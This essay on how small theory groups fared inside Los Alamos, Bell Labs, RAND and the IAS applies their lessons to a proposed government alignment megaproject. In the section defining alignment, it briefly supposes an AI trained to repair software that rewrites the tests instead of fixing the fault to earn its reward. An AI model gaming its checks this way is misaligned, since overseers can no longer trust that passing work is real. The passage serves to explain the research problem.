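# Small theory groups inside large scientific and military programs, and what an alignment megaproject could take from them

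## What a theory group is and what it needs protection from

A theory group is a small team of researchers who produce concepts, proofs, models and calculations rather than devices or experiments. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, a few American organizations kept theory groups whose work shaped physics, mathematics, computing and military strategy. Four matter most here: the Theoretical Division (T Division) of the Los Alamos laboratory, the mathematics and theoretical physics departments of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the Mathematics Division of the RAND Corporation, and the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, New Jersey. The first three were parts of larger organizations that paid for the theorists and surrounded them with other work, while the IAS was independent. A government that set up a large program on the alignment of AI systems would have to decide where to put its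 theorists, and each of these four organizations did this differently.

An example from RAND shows what theorists produce. *Mathematics at the RAND Corporation* (Brown, 1967) asks how to divide a fixed quantity *x* among ten uses to get the largest total return, where use *i* returns gᵢ(xᵢ). The obvious method is to cut the range into 100 steps and try every combination. Brown put the number of combinations at about 3 × 10¹¹, or ten years of work for a computer that makes a thousand evaluations a second. (An exact count gives about 4 × 10¹², so he underestimated the work.) Dynamic programming, a technique to which RAND mathematicians contributed, takes the uses one at a time. Let f₁(y) = g₁(y), the return from putting an amount *y* into use 1 alone. Let f₂(y) be the largest value of g₂(x₂) + f₁(y − x₂) for x₂ between 0 and *y*. Continuing in the same way gives the answer, f₁₀(x). Each step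 reuses the table of values from the step before, so the whole procedure needs only about 45,100 evaluations, or 45 seconds. Extra staff using the obvious method could not have closed that gap, yet a manager who counted finished calculations would have seen no output while somebody was working out the better method.

### How small the groups were

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build an atomic bomb, is the usual example of large-scale science. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its peak employment at around 125,000 people, in June 1944, and its cost at some $2 billion. Most of the money went to engineering and construction. The plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which produced the nuclear explosive, took around 80 percent of the total cost. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, took 4 percent, or about $80 million.

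The theorists were in turn a small part of Los Alamos. *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), counts 2,231 personnel in May 1945. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led T Division, recalled in a 1996 interview that it began with 20 or 30 members and ended with about a hundred (Bethe, 2008, *Becoming director of the Los Alamos Theoretical Division*). If his memory was right, the division held between 4 and 5 percent of the laboratory's people and less than 0.1 percent of the project's. In proportion to its headcount, its costs would have been less than $4 million, and they were probably lower still because the group had no accelerators or foundries.

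These numbers don't measure how much the theorists contributed. Bethe's view was that "everything started with theory". But because a theory group is so small, a program needs few resources to protect it and can easily damage it. Hardly anyone in a program of 125,000 would notice if twenty people moved from a theory group of a hundred to an urgent calculation, but the group would lose a fifth of its strength.

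### How a large program wears a theory group down

Deadlines are part of what a theory group needs protection from. Los Alamos had to have a bomb ready by the time the plants had delivered enough fissile material for one, so each question had to be answered by a certain date. A deadline like that concentrates effort, but it also pushes aside any question whose answer might come too late to use, however important it is in the long run.

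Requests for calculations and advice do more harm to a theory group's research. They are hard to refuse because they are usually reasonable, and the engineer who asks has never heard of the research they interrupt. Fry, who led the mathematicians at Bell Labs, described the work of mathematical specialists in industry as essentially consultative in *Industrial Mathematics* (1941). Brown estimated that in 1967 perhaps two-thirds of RAND's mathematicians were working on military, economic or social problems with a mathematical component rather than writing papers for mathematical journals. He did not think their talents were wasted. He argued that mathematical training had made J. P. Morgan a better banker, though Morgan's professor at Göttingen had begged him to stay in mathematics. That is a fair point, and a theorist who never hears an engineer's question may also miss a good problem. Both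 are reasons to limit service work rather than abolish it.

Military secrecy normally relies on compartmentalization, which gives each worker only the information needed for their own task. A machinist can often work under that rule, but a theorist whose job is to connect results from different parts of a program cannot, because nobody knows beforehand which results will connect. Hawkins and colleagues report that many of the scientists Los Alamos hoped to recruit had encountered compartmentalization in other war research and vigorously opposed it. The laboratory allowed free discussion inside its fence and in exchange accepted severe isolation from the outside. Wellerstein notes that the vast majority of workers in the Manhattan Project as a whole did not know its final purpose, and that Soviet intelligence still infiltrated it deeply.

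A theory group also needs protection from managers who cannot judge its work. Anyone can see whether a pump runs, but a half-finished proof looks much like a failed one, and a wrong idea in fluent mathematics can impress people for years. A manager without the training to tell the difference falls back on reputation, the number of reports, or whichever theorist explains things best in meetings. The alternative is to delegate. In *Early RAND as a Talent Incubator*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who worked at RAND in the 1950s, describes founders from the aerospace industry who had acquired, "by some mysterious process", a deep respect for scientific talent, and who left young researchers almost unsupervised.

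Budgets tied to deliverables do a less visible kind of harm. A theorist who must promise a named result by a named date will promise something already half done. Block funding, which is granted for a body of research rather than for named tasks, avoids this, but someone has to justify it to the funders. The Manhattan Project mostly avoided having to justify its spending by keeping it secret. Its early research money came from funds at President Roosevelt's discretion, officials kept Congress out, and the cost rose to five times the original estimate of $400 million. A peacetime program could hardly copy this and perhaps should not try. The wartime money also did not last. Wellerstein describes an American nuclear program that languished until the late 1940s.

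Of the pressures on a theory group, adding staff is the easiest to mistake for help. The planners of Los Alamos expected a scientific staff of about one hundred and a somewhat larger total. Nobody foresaw that the laboratory would grow to more than two thousand people, with most of the growth in engineering, explosives and workshops. Such growth may be right for an engineering task, but in a theory group each new member needs time from somebody who already understands the problem, so the people who understand it best become supervisors.

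### The five protections

A protection, in what follows, is any rule or practice that secures one of five things for theorists.

- Choice of problems: the theorists themselves decide, within some broad limit, what to work on and when to drop it.
- Steady money: salaries and support continue for years without depending on a particular result, and the patron cannot easily withdraw them when priorities change.
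- Access to information: theorists can see the data, plans and results that bear on their problems, including secret ones, and can discuss them with colleagues.
- Judgment by competent peers: people able to follow the work decide whether it is good, and their opinion governs hiring, promotion and continuation.
- Limits on service work: some rule, habit or powerful person keeps calculation, advice and administration for the rest of the host from filling the theorists' time.

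An organization can grant one of these and withhold another. *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), a collection of staff recollections, includes a memoir by Ed Barlow, who joined RAND's Electronics Department in 1948. Barlow remembered that researchers were free to pick their topics and that their work went through critical internal review. In 1960 he told RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to find others. Collbohm said that he could, but that there would be no money to pay him. Barlow could choose his problems only from those that one patron would fund.

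The protections also conflict with each other. The surest way to give theorists access to secret results is to put them inside the program that produces them, but there anyone who wants a calculation can easily ask them for it. Moving them away reduces these requests, but they then learn less about the program's actual problems. Peer judgment is also risky, because a closed group of theorists can keep approving each other's work after it has stopped making progress.

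### The four organizations

The four hosts differ so much in size and purpose that the table serves for orientation only, and several of its figures are estimates.

| Organization | Founded | Patron | Purpose | Theory group | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1943 | US Army, with the University of California as contractor | Design and build an atomic bomb | 20–30 at first, about 100 by the end (estimate, from memory) | 2,231 people in May 1945 |
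| Bell Labs | 1925 | AT&T and Western Electric, in equal shares | Design and support telephone equipment | Tens of people (rough estimate) | About 3,600 people at its founding |
| RAND | 1946 as a project, 1948 as a corporation | US Army Air Forces, then the US Air Force | Research and advice for the air force | About 70 mathematicians in 1967, of whom about 24 published mathematics (estimates) | 509 professional staff in 1967 |
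| IAS | 1930 | Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld, private donors | Scholarship without teaching duties | Six professors of mathematics in the mid-1930s, plus visitors | The institute itself, about 100 people with visitors (rough estimate) |

The entry for Bell Labs is the vaguest. The American Institute of Physics's *Bell Telephone Laboratories* says that the principal work was the equipment that Western Electric built for the telephone companies, and that only "a few workers" did basic research of any kind, theoretical or experimental. The RAND figures, which come from Brown, are too late to describe the Mathematics Division of the 1940s. RAND began under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, and RAND's *Our History* gives its original purpose as keeping the civilian brainpower that had helped to win the war. Nearly everybody at RAND did research or analysis of some sort,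 so deadlines and requests from its sponsor, the Air Force, threatened the mathematicians more than those from RAND itself.

### Alignment and the idea of a megaproject

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. For example, a developer might train a system to repair software and reward it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. A system that rewrites the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the fault. A programmer can tell which happened by inspecting the changes, but not when the system's work is beyond the programmer's ability to check.

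Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train models, measure how often they misbehave, and try out remedies. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on definitions, arguments and mathematics. One question is what it means for a system to have one goal and not another that would produce the same behavior in every test so far. Another is under what conditions a system would accept correction that interferes with its goal.

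An alignment megaproject is a proposed government-led program that would spend billions of dollars on alignment under central direction. People may be too quick to compare it to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein found calls for new Manhattan Projects on cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements, and thought the model suited only existential threats on the scale of a feared Nazi bomb. Those who propose an alignment megaproject generally believe they face such a threat. Even if they do, the money might not speed up the research.

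Some hold that adding researchers would not speed up conceptual work, or not in proportion. One reason is that some steps depend on earlier ones. A proof needs the right definition, and finding it often requires someone to see why the previous definition failed. Suppose that a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and that *n* researchers can divide the rest perfectly. The work then goes faster by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n), a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If *s* is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, ten researchers work 1.8 times as fast as one, a hundred work just under twice as fast, and no number of researchers can more than double the speed. Communication also limits the gain, since ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk and a hundred people form 4,950. Another limit is the shortage of people able to tell a good result from a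 bad one.

A large group also has an advantage when nobody knows which approach will work, because its members can try different approaches at once. If each researcher independently has a 1 percent chance per year of finding the needed idea, ten researchers have roughly a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds within the year, and a hundred have a 63 percent chance. This calculation depends on independence, and researchers who were trained by the same few teachers and are paid by the same central office may well all try the same thing. Los Alamos does not settle whether a large group is better, because much of the thinking came before the hiring. Hawkins and colleagues note that when the laboratory opened, the physicist Robert Serber's early estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, were already correct to within a reasonable error.

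### Where to house theorists

Los Alamos represents the view that theorists belong inside the mission laboratory. There they see the real problems and the latest measurements, and experiments expose wrong calculations within weeks. The arrangement can also outlast the emergency that created it. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes T Division as its only division with an uninterrupted history since the war. Of the things a theory group needs protected, this arrangement protects the theorists' time least.

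In the Bell Labs model, the theory group is a department inside a company, and managers shield it from the company's daily business. The theorists get practical problems and some freedom not to work on them. This arrangement depends on the managers and on the company having enough money to wait for results.

At RAND, the theorists worked for an independent contractor with a single military patron. They had access to secret problems without taking military orders, and Rescher estimates that about a quarter of the early research had little or no immediate military relevance. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the patron's tolerance, which the contractor cannot enforce.

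The IAS is fully separate from any program, with an endowment, permanent posts and no duties to one. No other arrangement better protects a group's funding or its freedom to choose problems. But the group gets no access to a program's secrets, and nobody has the job of turning its theorems into something the program can use.

A sceptic would say that unusually able people, in fields ready for rapid progress, would have done well under almost any sensible management. RAND's veterans disagree about this. Rescher thinks the rules made the difference, above all the requirement to work on the premises during business hours, with office doors open and time to spare. Digby attributes RAND's success to attracting bright, dedicated people early on, though he also credits managers who tolerated strange habits and an Air Force that permitted projects beyond its own interests. Both men were judging from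 inside one organization and could not compare it with similar people working under different rules. If the sceptic is right, a government planning an alignment program should worry mainly about whom it can recruit, and the choice among the four arrangements matters chiefly because some would attract better people than others.

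## Theorists inside the mission laboratory at Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

The best argument for housing theorists inside the project they serve comes from the year before Los Alamos opened. In 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed theoretical work on the bomb from Berkeley with a small group, while groups at nine universities and institutes made the measurements they needed. In paragraph 1.5 of their history, Hawkins and colleagues write that having no single location seriously hampered even the first specifications and would have made the engineering impossible. The scattered groups came together at Los Alamos in the spring of 1943, with Oppenheimer as director.

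Distance mattered because theory and experiment depended on each other from month to month. The theorists estimated what a bomb would need, the estimates showed which measurements were worth making, and each new measurement changed the estimates. Engineers and chemists could not wait for final numbers, so they designed from the ones they had. Mistakes in the theory could also be very expensive. By April 1943 the government had committed itself to producing plutonium in quantity, although no experiment had yet shown that plutonium would behave as the theorists expected. The first physics experiment completed at Los Alamos, in July 1943, supported their expectations.

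Because they worked next to the experiments, the theorists also soon found out when they were wrong. In 1944 they predicted almost exactly how much fuel a small experimental reactor would need, which raised their standing in the laboratory. They acknowledged that some of the accuracy was luck, because they had made several blind assumptions. In a later series of experiments their predictions missed by about 50 percent. Putting newer measurements into the same calculation reduced the gap, and they concluded that the old measurements, not the theory, were probably at fault. Theorists at another institution could have done the same work, but only after learning of the discrepancy and obtaining the new data.

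### The secrecy bargain

To work this closely, the scientists had to reach an agreement with the army about compartmentalization. Hawkins and colleagues describe the agreement in paragraphs 1.8 to 1.10. The scientists considered free communication inside the laboratory indispensable because nobody could list the laboratory's problems in advance, and physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve them together by a fixed date.

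The army could allow this if it cut the laboratory off more strictly from the outside, which required an isolated site. The military authorities chose a school on a mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe. They had their own reasons for wanting isolation, which the scientists' views strengthened.

The bargain also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, with an intelligence officer to advise him. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory and a commanding officer ran the army post, and both reported to General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project. Under this arrangement, the army could not control what scientists told each other, and Groves knew whom to hold responsible if secrets escaped.

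Oppenheimer delegated the security of staff and their families to David Hawkins, who later wrote the wartime volume of the history. In it he describes, and sometimes defends, rules he had helped to administer. He worked with a committee that included two of the laboratory's scientists, and they had a strong reason to be strict, since a serious breach might have led the army to impose harsher controls.

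For about a year and a half, until the autumn of 1944, staff could not travel outside a limited area or meet acquaintances from outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. When a rumor spread that somebody was secretly opening letters, Groves ordered an investigation, which found nothing. Many members of the laboratory then asked for official censorship so that they would at least know what was happening to their letters, and it began in December 1943.

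### The Board, the Council and the Colloquium

Even with the barriers removed, theorists' results needed a channel to the people who would use them, and the most important one was the Governing Board. Its members were Oppenheimer, the division leaders (including Bethe of T Division), the main administrators and the people responsible for technical liaison. The Board heard the latest calculations and measurements and used them to set specifications for the engineers and chemists, so a theorist's result could become an instruction to another division without going through any outside body.

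This access took up a good deal of Bethe's time. For the first eight months the Board spent perhaps two-thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport, salaries and morale. It once decided who should get a pickup truck, and in May 1943 it assigned the last six apartments.

The Coordinating Council sat below the Board and consisted of the group leaders and everyone above them. It mostly heard reports and rarely made policy. Together, its members were in touch with everyone in the laboratory, so it also let the leadership know what people thought. One policy question it received was which employees should have unrestricted access to classified information. Only the scientific staff, meaning people with scientific degrees or equivalent training, could exchange information freely within the laboratory.

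All of the scientific staff could attend a weekly Colloquium, and anyone who went regularly would get a fairly complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. In paragraph 3.11, Hawkins and colleagues accept that the Colloquium appeared to be the greatest security hazard of all the channels of communication, and the hardest to justify on narrow technical grounds. They argue that its purpose was to give the staff a complete picture, and that withholding anything essential would have defeated that purpose and compromised the policy on which the laboratory rested. In practice, speakers could leave out many details that mattered militarily but had little scientific interest, and they sometimes omitted quantities.

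This defense is weaker than it looks. The history gives no example of a problem that the Colloquium solved, and describes it mainly as a way to keep up a sense of common effort. Most technical information traveled through division and group meetings, informal conversations and written reports, and a strict security officer could have cancelled the Colloquium and kept all of those. Hawkins also signed his preface in August 1946, before it was public that Klaus Fuchs, a theorist on the British staff at Los Alamos, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs confessed in 1950. His case shows that guarding a laboratory's perimeter does not stop a spy who is authorized to work inside. But compartmentalization did not keep Soviet agents out of the rest of the Manhattan Project either.

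By the middle of 1944 the Governing Board had more work than it could handle. Oppenheimer replaced it with an Administrative Board and a Technical Board, and Bethe sat on both. As the schedule tightened, the Technical Board stopped meeting, and specialized committees took over its work. One of them, the "Cowpuncher" Committee, directed the laboratory's main program from March 1945. None of its six members came from T Division. Bethe still advised on the design of one component, but theorists seem to have had less say in the program as a whole once the main questions were about production and scheduling.

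### T Division under Bethe

According to Bethe, Los Alamos had divisions because colleagues told Oppenheimer that he could not direct everything himself. They wanted him to copy the Radiation Laboratory, MIT's wartime radar laboratory, where Bethe had worked. Each division there had perhaps five to ten groups of five to ten scientists each. Oppenheimer's colleagues also recommended Bethe to lead the theorists.

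A division built on that pattern would have 25 to 100 scientists, and T Division stayed close to that range throughout the war. It also grew more slowly than the laboratory as a whole. Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory's working population doubled about every nine months, a little more than a sixfold increase in two years. Bethe recalled that the number of theorists rose only three- to fivefold over the whole period.

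The division was loosely organized at first. Bethe's memorandum of 6 May 1943, *Theoretical group organization*, was one page long. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's early structure, lists Edward Teller, Robert Serber, Victor Weisskopf and Richard Feynman as the first group heads. The mathematician Donald Flanders arrived later in the summer of 1943 to form a computing group. Most of the early work concerned how much nuclear material a bomb would need and how efficiently it would explode. The division got its formal structure in March 1944, after the laboratory's priorities had changed. The table is based on Hawkins and colleagues, with simplified descriptions of the work.

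| Group | Work | Leader in March 1944 | Leader in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Theory of implosion; at first also the hydrogen bomb | Edward Teller | Rudolf Peierls |
| T-2 | Diffusion theory; at first also machine calculation | Robert Serber | Robert Serber |
| T-3 | Efficiency; support for experiments | Victor Weisskopf | Victor Weisskopf |
| T-4 | Diffusion problems | Richard Feynman | Richard Feynman |
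| T-5 | Hand computation | Donald Flanders | Donald Flanders |
| T-6 | Machine computation | (formed September 1944) | Eldred Nelson |
| T-7 | Damage from explosions | (formed November 1944) | Joseph Hirschfelder |
| T-8 | Possible future weapons | (formed May 1945) | George Placzek |

The groups' work overlapped more than the table suggests. The division had two groups on diffusion, but every group worked on it at some point. The main equation had no known exact solution, and at first the theorists could solve it only by making four simplifying assumptions. By the summer of 1944 they had eliminated the need for one, shown that two others caused little error in most cases, and begun to relax the last. The theorists kept up this mathematical research inside a weapons laboratory because every improvement gave the designers more reliable numbers.

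The division also had its own computing staff. At the Governing Board's first meeting, in March 1943, someone reported with some triumph that the laboratory had borrowed a calculating machine from Berkeley. Flanders's computing group later did so many calculations for the other theorists that, according to Hawkins and colleagues, the division's work would have been impossible without it. One set of equations was still too difficult to solve by hand, so the theorists tried a simplified version, but they could hardly interpret the results.

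The theorists solved the problem with IBM machines that the division had ordered for a different group of difficult calculations. By the time the machines arrived in early April 1944, the theorists had prepared the new equations for them. The first results were so good that the theorists dropped the simplified version. Peierls's group soon took full responsibility for these calculations, and in September a separate group was set up for the machines. The machines gave the theorists more computing capacity than a hand-computing group could offer, and they were free to use it on a new problem when one came up.

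### Work for other divisions

The division spent much of its time on other groups' problems. Hawkins and colleagues report in paragraph 5.60 that every experimental group had theorists assigned to it. Before an experiment, the theorists worked out whether the planned design would be accurate enough to make it worth doing. Afterwards they helped interpret the data. The work ranged from routine calculations to problems on which the theorists had considerable independence.

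Some of this work also helped the theory, so not all of these hours were taken away from research. The theorists needed accurate measurements for their own calculations, so it was in their interest to help design the experiments that produced them. Feynman proposed an experiment that nobody performed in its original form, but experimenters used its principle in several others.

After August 1944 the service role became more formal. The laboratory reorganized around implosion, its most urgent program, and the theorists, chemists and experimental physicists came to regard themselves as service divisions for it. T Division had the most thorough plan of the three. It assigned each theoretical group to particular experimental groups, so theorists and experimenters knew whom they would be working with. The theorists attended those groups' meetings, followed their work and gave advice when asked.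 The plan did not limit how much help the experimenters could request. In paragraph 11.21 Hawkins and colleagues say that consulting continued to take up a considerable part of the division's time. They do not say how much, so readers cannot tell from the history what share of the theorists' effort went into their own problems.

By December 1943, according to paragraph 2.6 of the history, production demands and innumerable small problems had led the laboratory's physicists away from some fundamental questions. They had neglected the fission process itself, which made it hard to predict some important effects reliably.

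The laboratory responded by bringing in consultants who had full access to the work but no routine duties. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had taught many of the people there, arrived in December 1943 and returned for several long visits. His interest in the neglected questions led to new theoretical work and experiments that cleared up many of them. Most of the staff were nuclear physicists with little experience of hydrodynamics, and their work on it was too formal and mathematical. They gained much of their physical understanding of the subject from conversations with the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who also warned them in May 1944 of an instability that could have serious consequences for the design.

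Bohr and Taylor could do this partly because the laboratory did not depend on them for the next week's calculations. Their success suggests giving theorists access to a mission while leaving some of them free from its daily work.

Some questions were still open at the deadline. Shortly before the first test, in July 1945, T Division predicted an explosion equivalent to between 5,000 and 13,000 tons of TNT. The official figure afterwards was 17,000 tons. The theorists had left out one effect that they knew might make the explosion much larger, because they could not calculate it reliably. A recalculation that used a measurement from the test and dropped some pessimistic assumptions gave almost exactly the official figure. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this agreement concealed several unsolved problems, including the omitted effect. The prediction was still good enough for the project, which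 needed to know only that the weapon would work.

### The decision of 28 October 1943

The clearest example of what theorists could do inside the laboratory is its choice between two ways of assembling the nuclear material in the bomb. In April 1943 the laboratory put most of its effort into the gun method, which was closer to existing engineering, and kept implosion as a fallback. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer was almost alone in believing implosion was better. He presented a theoretical analysis at a meeting in late April and began work almost immediately, but with low priority.

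The mathematician John von Neumann, who held several other posts, came as a consultant that autumn. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who was studying how an aircraft could carry the bomb, visited Los Alamos in September and found von Neumann already arguing for a more ambitious version of implosion. T Division then took up the subject, and a rough analysis and one further step of reasoning suggested that implosion had advantages the gun could not match. On 28 October the Governing Board reviewed the implosion program and decided to strengthen it.

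The ordnance side took much longer to change. Its staff, workshops and test ranges served the gun program, and Hawkins and colleagues say in paragraph 4.21 that this work could not be redirected quickly. Implosion's actual priority rose slowly as new people arrived and their organization improved, and it matched the gun's only at the end of 1943. George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert who had begun as a consultant in autumn 1943, joined the staff in February 1944 and took full charge of the implosion program's administration in April.

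Construction of the casting plant for the explosive charges began in the winter of 1943, and the plan called for full operation in April 1944. Experienced workers were almost impossible to find, so the laboratory staffed the plant largely with soldiers, many without relevant training. Steady production on a reasonable scale did not start until August, ten months after the Board's decision.

In the summer of 1944 new measurements showed that the gun method would not work with plutonium, which left implosion as the only practical alternative. No experiment had yet given good reason to expect implosion to succeed. But the laboratory already had plants, test ranges and months of experience with it, because the Board had acted before the gun method failed. In August Oppenheimer reorganized most of the laboratory around implosion.

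This is strong evidence for having theorists close to decision makers, but weaker evidence that a permanent, resident theory group was what mattered. The proposal came from a visiting consultant, and Neddermeyer's analysis had been available for about six months without changing the laboratory's priorities. His case may have been incomplete, or the Board may have found von Neumann easier to believe. Even after October, the laboratory did not at first see how much it stood to gain, though Hawkins and colleagues say in paragraph 4.23 that in retrospect it should have.

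### Teller's separate group

A laboratory with a deadline also has to decide what to do about work that will not be ready in time. At Los Alamos this was the hydrogen bomb, which the staff called the Super. Teller had led the work on it since 1942, when it took up a good part of a summer conference in Berkeley. The laboratory's policy was to continue this work, mainly as theory and with lower priority than the fission bomb, and in May 1943 a review committee appointed by Groves recommended the same.

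Because the Super had lower priority, T Division did no systematic work on it until the autumn of 1943, when Teller asked for a more intensive effort. Even then, he and his group were largely busy with more urgent problems. In February 1944 the Governing Board reviewed the Super again and concluded that developing it would probably take much longer than expected. Richard Tolman, who attended as Groves's adviser, argued that the laboratory had a long-range obligation to investigate it, even if it was not needed in the war. The laboratory decided to continue the work in every way that did not interfere with the main program.

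The structure of March 1944 made this difficult because Teller's group was responsible for both the Super, a project for the distant future, and the theory of implosion, the laboratory's most urgent theoretical problem. Teller had to choose between them each week. In June Oppenheimer separated the two. Teller formed an independent group for the Super outside T Division, and Peierls, a member of the British mission, took over the implosion group. *The Manhattan Project*, a general history, describes the Super as always a distant second in priority, but says Oppenheimer thought it too important to ignore. In September, Teller's group joined a new division under the physicist Enrico Fermi.

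This arrangement was sensible. Teller could work on the Super without holding up the implosion calculations, and Bethe no longer had to ask for work from a group leader who was mainly interested in something else. It worked partly because Peierls was available to replace Teller. A smaller laboratory might have lost too much by letting Teller go. The new group still did some service work, making safety calculations for the plants that separated uranium.

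The move may also have had a less flattering reason. Hawkins warns in his preface that an official history has to leave out many subjective factors, including "the vagaries, of personality". A separate group can protect a long-range idea, but it can also remove a difficult colleague from a team while keeping him at the laboratory. The official account does not rule out that Oppenheimer had both purposes in mind.

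### Administration and liaison

Oppenheimer wanted Los Alamos to remain as much like an academic community as possible, and *The Manhattan Project* credits him with some success. As a result, scientists did much of the administration. In paragraph 3.22, Hawkins and colleagues explain that large-scale research was so new that there were no professional scientific administrators to hire. The laboratory could have employed a large staff who did not understand research, but it left most of the responsibility with the scientists instead. This brought greater unity, especially at the beginning, and "undeniably, a loss of administrative efficiency".

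Salaries were the worst problem. The personnel director, a physicist who had chaired a university department, proposed a pay policy in June 1943. The army and the University of California, which held the contract, did not approve it until February 1944, and until then the laboratory had no system for promoting people. Younger scientists sometimes earned less than technicians who ranked below them. The university could do little to help, because it had almost no say in policy at the site and security rules excluded its officers from technical discussions. Much of the burden fell on Oppenheimer, whose two senior administrators had both left by July 1943.

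It is hard to say how much of this a better administration could have prevented. Some of it came from wartime wage controls and from building a laboratory and a town at the same time. But letting scientists run things also took time from the science they were hired to do, and those who understood the program best usually had the most administration to do.

The secrecy bargain had removed most of the barriers between people at Los Alamos, but it left strong ones between the laboratory and the rest of the Manhattan Project. The review committee of May 1943 noticed that the laboratory had learned, somewhat by accident, about a material that might be useful in a bomb, and it recommended more systematic contact with other sites.

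Rules agreed in June 1943 limited contact with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Only named representatives could exchange information, and only on approved subjects. They could write letters, or the Los Alamos representatives could travel to Chicago. Other members of the laboratory needed special permission from Groves's office to visit. Only three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of when the plants would deliver large amounts of nuclear material.

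Those estimates set the laboratory's deadline. During the first summer they were vague, incomplete and contradictory, and the Governing Board said they made scheduling impossible. The Board asked for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge, one of the production sites. In November 1943, after months of requests, the laboratory got permission for Oppenheimer to visit. Hawkins and colleagues say in paragraph 3.15 that the situation improved somewhat on its own in the spring of 1944, when material began to arrive.

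The theorists also lost time by working apart from others in their field. They developed one of their main methods for the diffusion problem independently, and only later found that it extended a procedure the astrophysicist E. A. Milne had used for problems about stars. Extending another method to a harder case proved extremely laborious. A considerably easier technique already existed at the allied laboratory in Montreal, and it reached Los Alamos in June 1944.

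## A research department shielded by its company at Bell Labs

Los Alamos could leave many fundamental questions until after the war, but a telephone company that expects to run the same network for fifty years gains much less by putting them off. This is the best reason for such a company to employ theorists permanently. Its engineers keep meeting the same questions in new forms: how many conversations a cable can carry, how to amplify a voice without distorting it, how many switches an exchange needs. A theorist who answers one of these in general terms saves the company work on every later system.

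Engineers with a production date, however, will use up a theorist's time on the system they are building now. Fry, who ran the mathematics group at Bell Labs, warned in 1941 that urgent jobs in industry usually push aside important ones, and he set out rules to help managers prevent this. Mervin Kelly, who directed research and was president of the laboratories from 1951 to 1959, had a different reason for shielding researchers. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at 'the idea factory'* (2025) quotes a history by the journalist Jon Gertner, who writes that Kelly gave many of them room because most attempts to make something new in technology fail. In *The Work and Environment of the Physicist* (1957), Kelly told physicists that before the twentieth century, new knowledge of physics had little effect on society until very long after its discovery. A company has to be able to wait to profit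 from that kind of knowledge.

### From the telephone bill to the research area

AT&T owned the local telephone companies, a long-distance division and Western Electric, which made the equipment. Together with Bell Labs they formed the Bell System. Noll (2015), an engineer at Bell Labs in the 1960s, explains in *Memories* that Western Electric paid for most of the development work there. AT&T paid for most of the research, mainly with a fee it collected from each local company's revenue, so part of every telephone bill went to the research area.

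In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development, including about 0.3 percent on research alone. For a customer with a ten-dollar phone bill, that came to about 28 cents for research and development, of which about 3 cents went to research.

Noll writes that Bell Labs had over 14,000 staff in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981, and that for most of its history about 6 percent of its staff worked in the formal Research Area. That would be roughly 850 people in 1965 and 1,450 in 1981, of whom a small minority were theorists. Alfred MacRae, a former director at the laboratories, puts the share at 10 percent in his foreword to Noll's book. Research took about 12 percent of the budget, but that figure includes research that the development departments did.

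Regulation made this spending easier. Regulators set telephone prices so that the company could recover its costs, including research, and earn a reasonable return on its capital. AT&T could therefore, within limits, pass on to its customers the expense of a failed project, which would have reduced an ordinary company's profits. No competitor could undercut it by skipping research. Gertner (2026) argues in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* that the lack of competition let engineers work on difficult ideas for decades. They first conceived of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s.

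The company was also well placed to use what it learned. It ran both the factories and the network, so an improvement to almost any part of telephony would save it money. That matters especially for theory, because nobody can predict which product a general result will help.

The government expected AT&T, in return for its monopoly, to stay in the communications business and to license its patents for a modest fee, so other companies could profit from its research. Customers had no choice about paying. Noll calls the Bell System a benevolent monopoly, but he had worked for it, and most of its customers had no other telephone company to compare it with.

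Money for basic research did not arrive automatically. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* calls the early commitment to such research "hit-or-miss", although the physicist Clinton Davisson showed at Bell Labs in 1927 that electrons behave as waves. During the Depression, Kelly had money to hire when most universities and companies did not, and he used it to recruit the physicist William Shockley and others. A memoir of Kelly from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits him with winning the support of AT&T's management and of the local companies. Frederick Kappel, a former chairman of AT&T, remembered that Kelly's aggressiveness got him into a lot of heated arguments.

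AT&T was open about funding research for the sake of telephone service. Its president, Leroy Wilson, told the staff in a message printed in the Bell Laboratories house magazine (Bell Laboratories, 1950) that technology had to come before the service, but that "the service idea comes before the technology". Researchers could work on questions far from any product as long as someone like Kelly could persuade people like Wilson that telephone service would eventually benefit.

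### The consulting rule

Fry based his rules on an account of how mathematicians differ from engineers. The typical mathematician, he wrote, trusts reasoning more than experiment, criticizes every detail of an argument, idealizes the situation and wants the most general answer. Given x³ − 1 = 0, a mathematician solves xⁿ − 1 = 0 instead. An engineer calls that a waste of time, and may be right for any single product. Because projects demand attention to one concrete case and a willingness to compromise, Fry concluded that people with these habits should not normally run them, and that the mathematician in industry should be "a consultant, not a project man".

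At Bell Labs, an engineer of any rank could take a question to the mathematicians without asking permission. The mathematician could answer without a work order or expense allowance, and did not have to write a report afterwards. Engineers did not have to consult the group, and no type of work was reserved for it. The laboratories spread the group's cost over all their activities, so engineers did not have to pay for advice from a project's budget.

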